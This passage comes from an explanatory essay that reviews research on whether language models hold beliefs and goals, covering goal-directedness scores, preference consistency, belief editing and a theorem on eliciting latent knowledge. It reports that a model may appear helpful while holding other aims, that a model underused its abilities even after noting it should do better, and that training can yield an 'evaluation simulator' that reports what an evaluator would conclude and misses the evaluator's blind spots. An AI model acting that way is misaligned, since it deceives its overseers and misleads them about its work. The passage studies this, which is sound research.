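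Another source of evidence is *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It often includes goals in plain language, but it can omit important steps or be wrong about why the model answered as it did. Chalmers also still defines belief and desire jointly. He regards the principle that systems do what they believe will bring about what they desire as "plausibly constitutive" of both, so anyone compiling a thought log would still have to interpret the two together.

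### Do models use their abilities for the goals they are given?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured whether models make full use of their abilities when they pursue a goal. Their score compares how well a model does with how well it could have done:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

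Suppose the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give towers that average 15 centimetres. The model measures blocks well enough that it could average 17, but its actual towers average 16, so its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its poor measurements allow. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues does not adjust for ability in this way.

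They tested eight assistants from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. The assistants acted as simple agents in a simulated world of three to five blocks, where they could measure and stack blocks by typing commands. Each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, so one reading of a 9-centimetre block would typically be wrong by about 0.9 centimetres, and the average of nine readings by about 0.3. The assistants were told in their instructions that repeated measurements would help.

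The researchers also tested how well each model could measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. Every model took more measurements per block in this task than when measuring was a step towards building something. In one run of a building task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take several measurements of each, and went ahead without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, although no block in this world was taller than that. The towers it built were not the best possible.

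Other results were better. Several models made full use of their abilities when they knew the heights and only had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to the maximum when they also had to build the towers, although random errors sometimes changed their actions. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same from task to task, which suggests that the score measures something stable about them. All eight models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better.

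The missing measurements, like the wrong door, could come from ignorance, another goal or a bad choice. Gemini's remark makes ignorance unlikely. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their output short and finish promptly, which would compete with the goal of measuring accurately. They also changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's effort through the prompt, without teaching it anything. The model did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

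Success is also ambiguous evidence of a system's aims. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that it becomes weaker evidence as the system grows more capable, because a system with other aims may find it useful to appear helpful. A wrong answer may reflect a model's motives rather than its ignorance.

### Do a model's choices reveal stable preferences?

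Everitt and colleagues gave models a goal and did not look for any others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what models prefer when they haven't been given a goal. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

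They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. Their method treats the utility of each outcome as varying at random around an average, so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

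Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences. They checked sets of three outcomes for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in models in a meaningful sense.

The low rate of cycles is good evidence that these answers follow some ranking, but it is less clear what the ranking represents. A model that always picked the option listed first would appear indifferent between all outcomes after averaging over both orders, so averaging hides how much the order of the options affects individual answers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' values looked consistent or inconsistent depending on how researchers asked about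 them, and in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from their choices.

*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), however, compared broad human values, such as tradition, stimulation and universalism, in moral dilemmas and found systematic cycles in nearly all the models it tested. The difference may be partly due to the options being compared. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 will often differ greatly in appeal, which makes cycles unlikely, whereas broad values may be almost tied.

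*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may have several consistent rankings and switch between them. If it used three rankings equally often (x over y over z, y over z over x, and z over x over y), it would choose x over y two-thirds of the time, and likewise y over z and z over x. Its usual choices would form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. The paper reports that such mixtures often predict new choices better than a single ranking does. This is evidence against ascribing one fixed set of goals to a model, but we could still ascribe different goals in different situations if we can say beforehand which will apply.

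Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on preferences that models stated. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results and estimated their preferences from those choices. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. But, as with the door robots, choices alone don't separate preference from belief. A model that ranks the parrot low may dislike parrots or may think they are hard to look after.

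### Changing a belief while keeping the goal

The crossed design would help with this problem. An experimenter could tell an assistant one of several facts, give it one of several goals, and test every combination. An internal test would go further by changing the model's representation of the fact and checking that the goal stayed the same.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) covers part of this with a test that does not involve goals. It studies how models represent the hidden state of a process as they read its output. A *belief state* here is a set of probabilities over the states the process might be in. The experimenters replaced one belief state with another in the model's activations and checked whether the model's later layers and output matched the new one. Because the belief state also contains the prediction of the next token, such an edit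 might work only by changing that prediction. The experimenters therefore also changed the belief without changing the prediction, and they report that this still had a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) alters beliefs and desires separately, but they belong to an agent whose movements a program is trying to predict. The program has one channel for which of 24 places the agent believes are open and another for what the agent desires. When the experimenters marked the agent's destination as closed in the belief channel, the program reliably gave that destination a lower probability, but only by about two percentage points after seeing a quarter of the route. Changes to the desire channel had large and consistent effects. The design resembles that of Evans and colleagues' walkers. The results show that a program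 can keep beliefs and desires apart when its builders give it separate channels for them, which language models don't have.

None of these experiments tests several bodies of knowledge with several goals in the same language model, and none edits a model's own belief and then checks its goals. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combines most of the tools needed for such experiments. It studies agents by probing for their beliefs, inferring their goals from their actions (inverse reinforcement learning) and directly changing their activations.

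### Can training make a model report what it believes?

We would need fewer of these methods if we could train a model to tell us honestly what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from June 2026, proves that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee this. A fact is *latent* for someone who can't observe it directly. In the paper's example, developers train a system to answer questions about weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed. They can check its answers about those measurements, but nobody recorded whether the sun was shining. The system may be able to work that out from the measurements, and the developers want it to tell them.

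The paper represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world and its goal as a utility function. An answer is *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most likely to be true. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report gives an honest decision that isn't truthful. An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses the best policy for its goal however its environment changes. With enough information, a sufficiently capable agent will be honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers looks like a sensible way to train for honesty.

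Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty without making a mistake, and developers train an agent on the labels. The agent may learn to report whether the code is correct, or it may become an *evaluation simulator*, which reports whatever the engineer would conclude. Both kinds of agent give the same 1,000 answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice, in which case the simulator calls the code correct. A theorem states that if an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any robustly capable agent over another may produce an evaluation simulator.

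If the engineer regularly misses one kind of fault during training, an agent gets more reward by learning to miss it too. The paper proves that when the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every robustly capable agent will be a simulator. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the agent can't predict them.

The main theorem shows what may happen, but not how likely it is. Training might favour honest agents for some reason other than reward, perhaps because predicting an engineer's errors takes more work. The result also covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, so developers could try to reward honesty directly with a probe. But researchers train probes on statements that people have labelled, so Herrmann and Levinstein's warning about widely believed statements applies here too. A probe might learn to detect what people accept as true,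 and developers who relied on it would face much the same ambiguity.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes, for simplicity, that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the agent is never wrong about what it observes, and that each question asks for the value of one variable. It leaves open what an honest answer would be if a question referred to something missing from the agent's model of the world. Its definition of honesty is also rather lenient. If a robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to the charger being behind A and 0.3 each to B and C, its honest answer is "A", even though it thinks that answer is probably wrong.

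The honest agent and the simulator may have the same beliefs about the code, including the fault the engineer missed. They differ only in what they are trying to do with those beliefs, and their behavior in training could not have shown which was which.

Measured against the five tests, the results so far are patchy.

| Test | Result | Evidence | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Mixed | Preferences estimated from choices describe later actions (*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*), but several rankings often predict better than one (*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*). Neither result rules out a rival account without beliefs | Language models making choices |
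| New goals | Mixed | Models apply some abilities fully to a goal they have just received, but measure less carefully when measuring is only a step towards it (Everitt and colleagues) | Assistants acting as simple agents |
| Revision | Mostly untested | Models represent the changing state of a process as they read (*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*), which doesn't show that they give better evidence more weight in choosing actions | Language models reading sequences |
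| Agreement | Mixed for facts, failed for preferences | Probes find more knowledge than output does (Gekhman and colleagues), and stated preferences differ from revealed ones | Mostly trained assistants |
| Editing | Mixed for beliefs, untested for whether goals stay the same | Edits worked in an Othello network but only in one direction for the Eiffel Tower (Chalmers) | A game-playing network and a base model |
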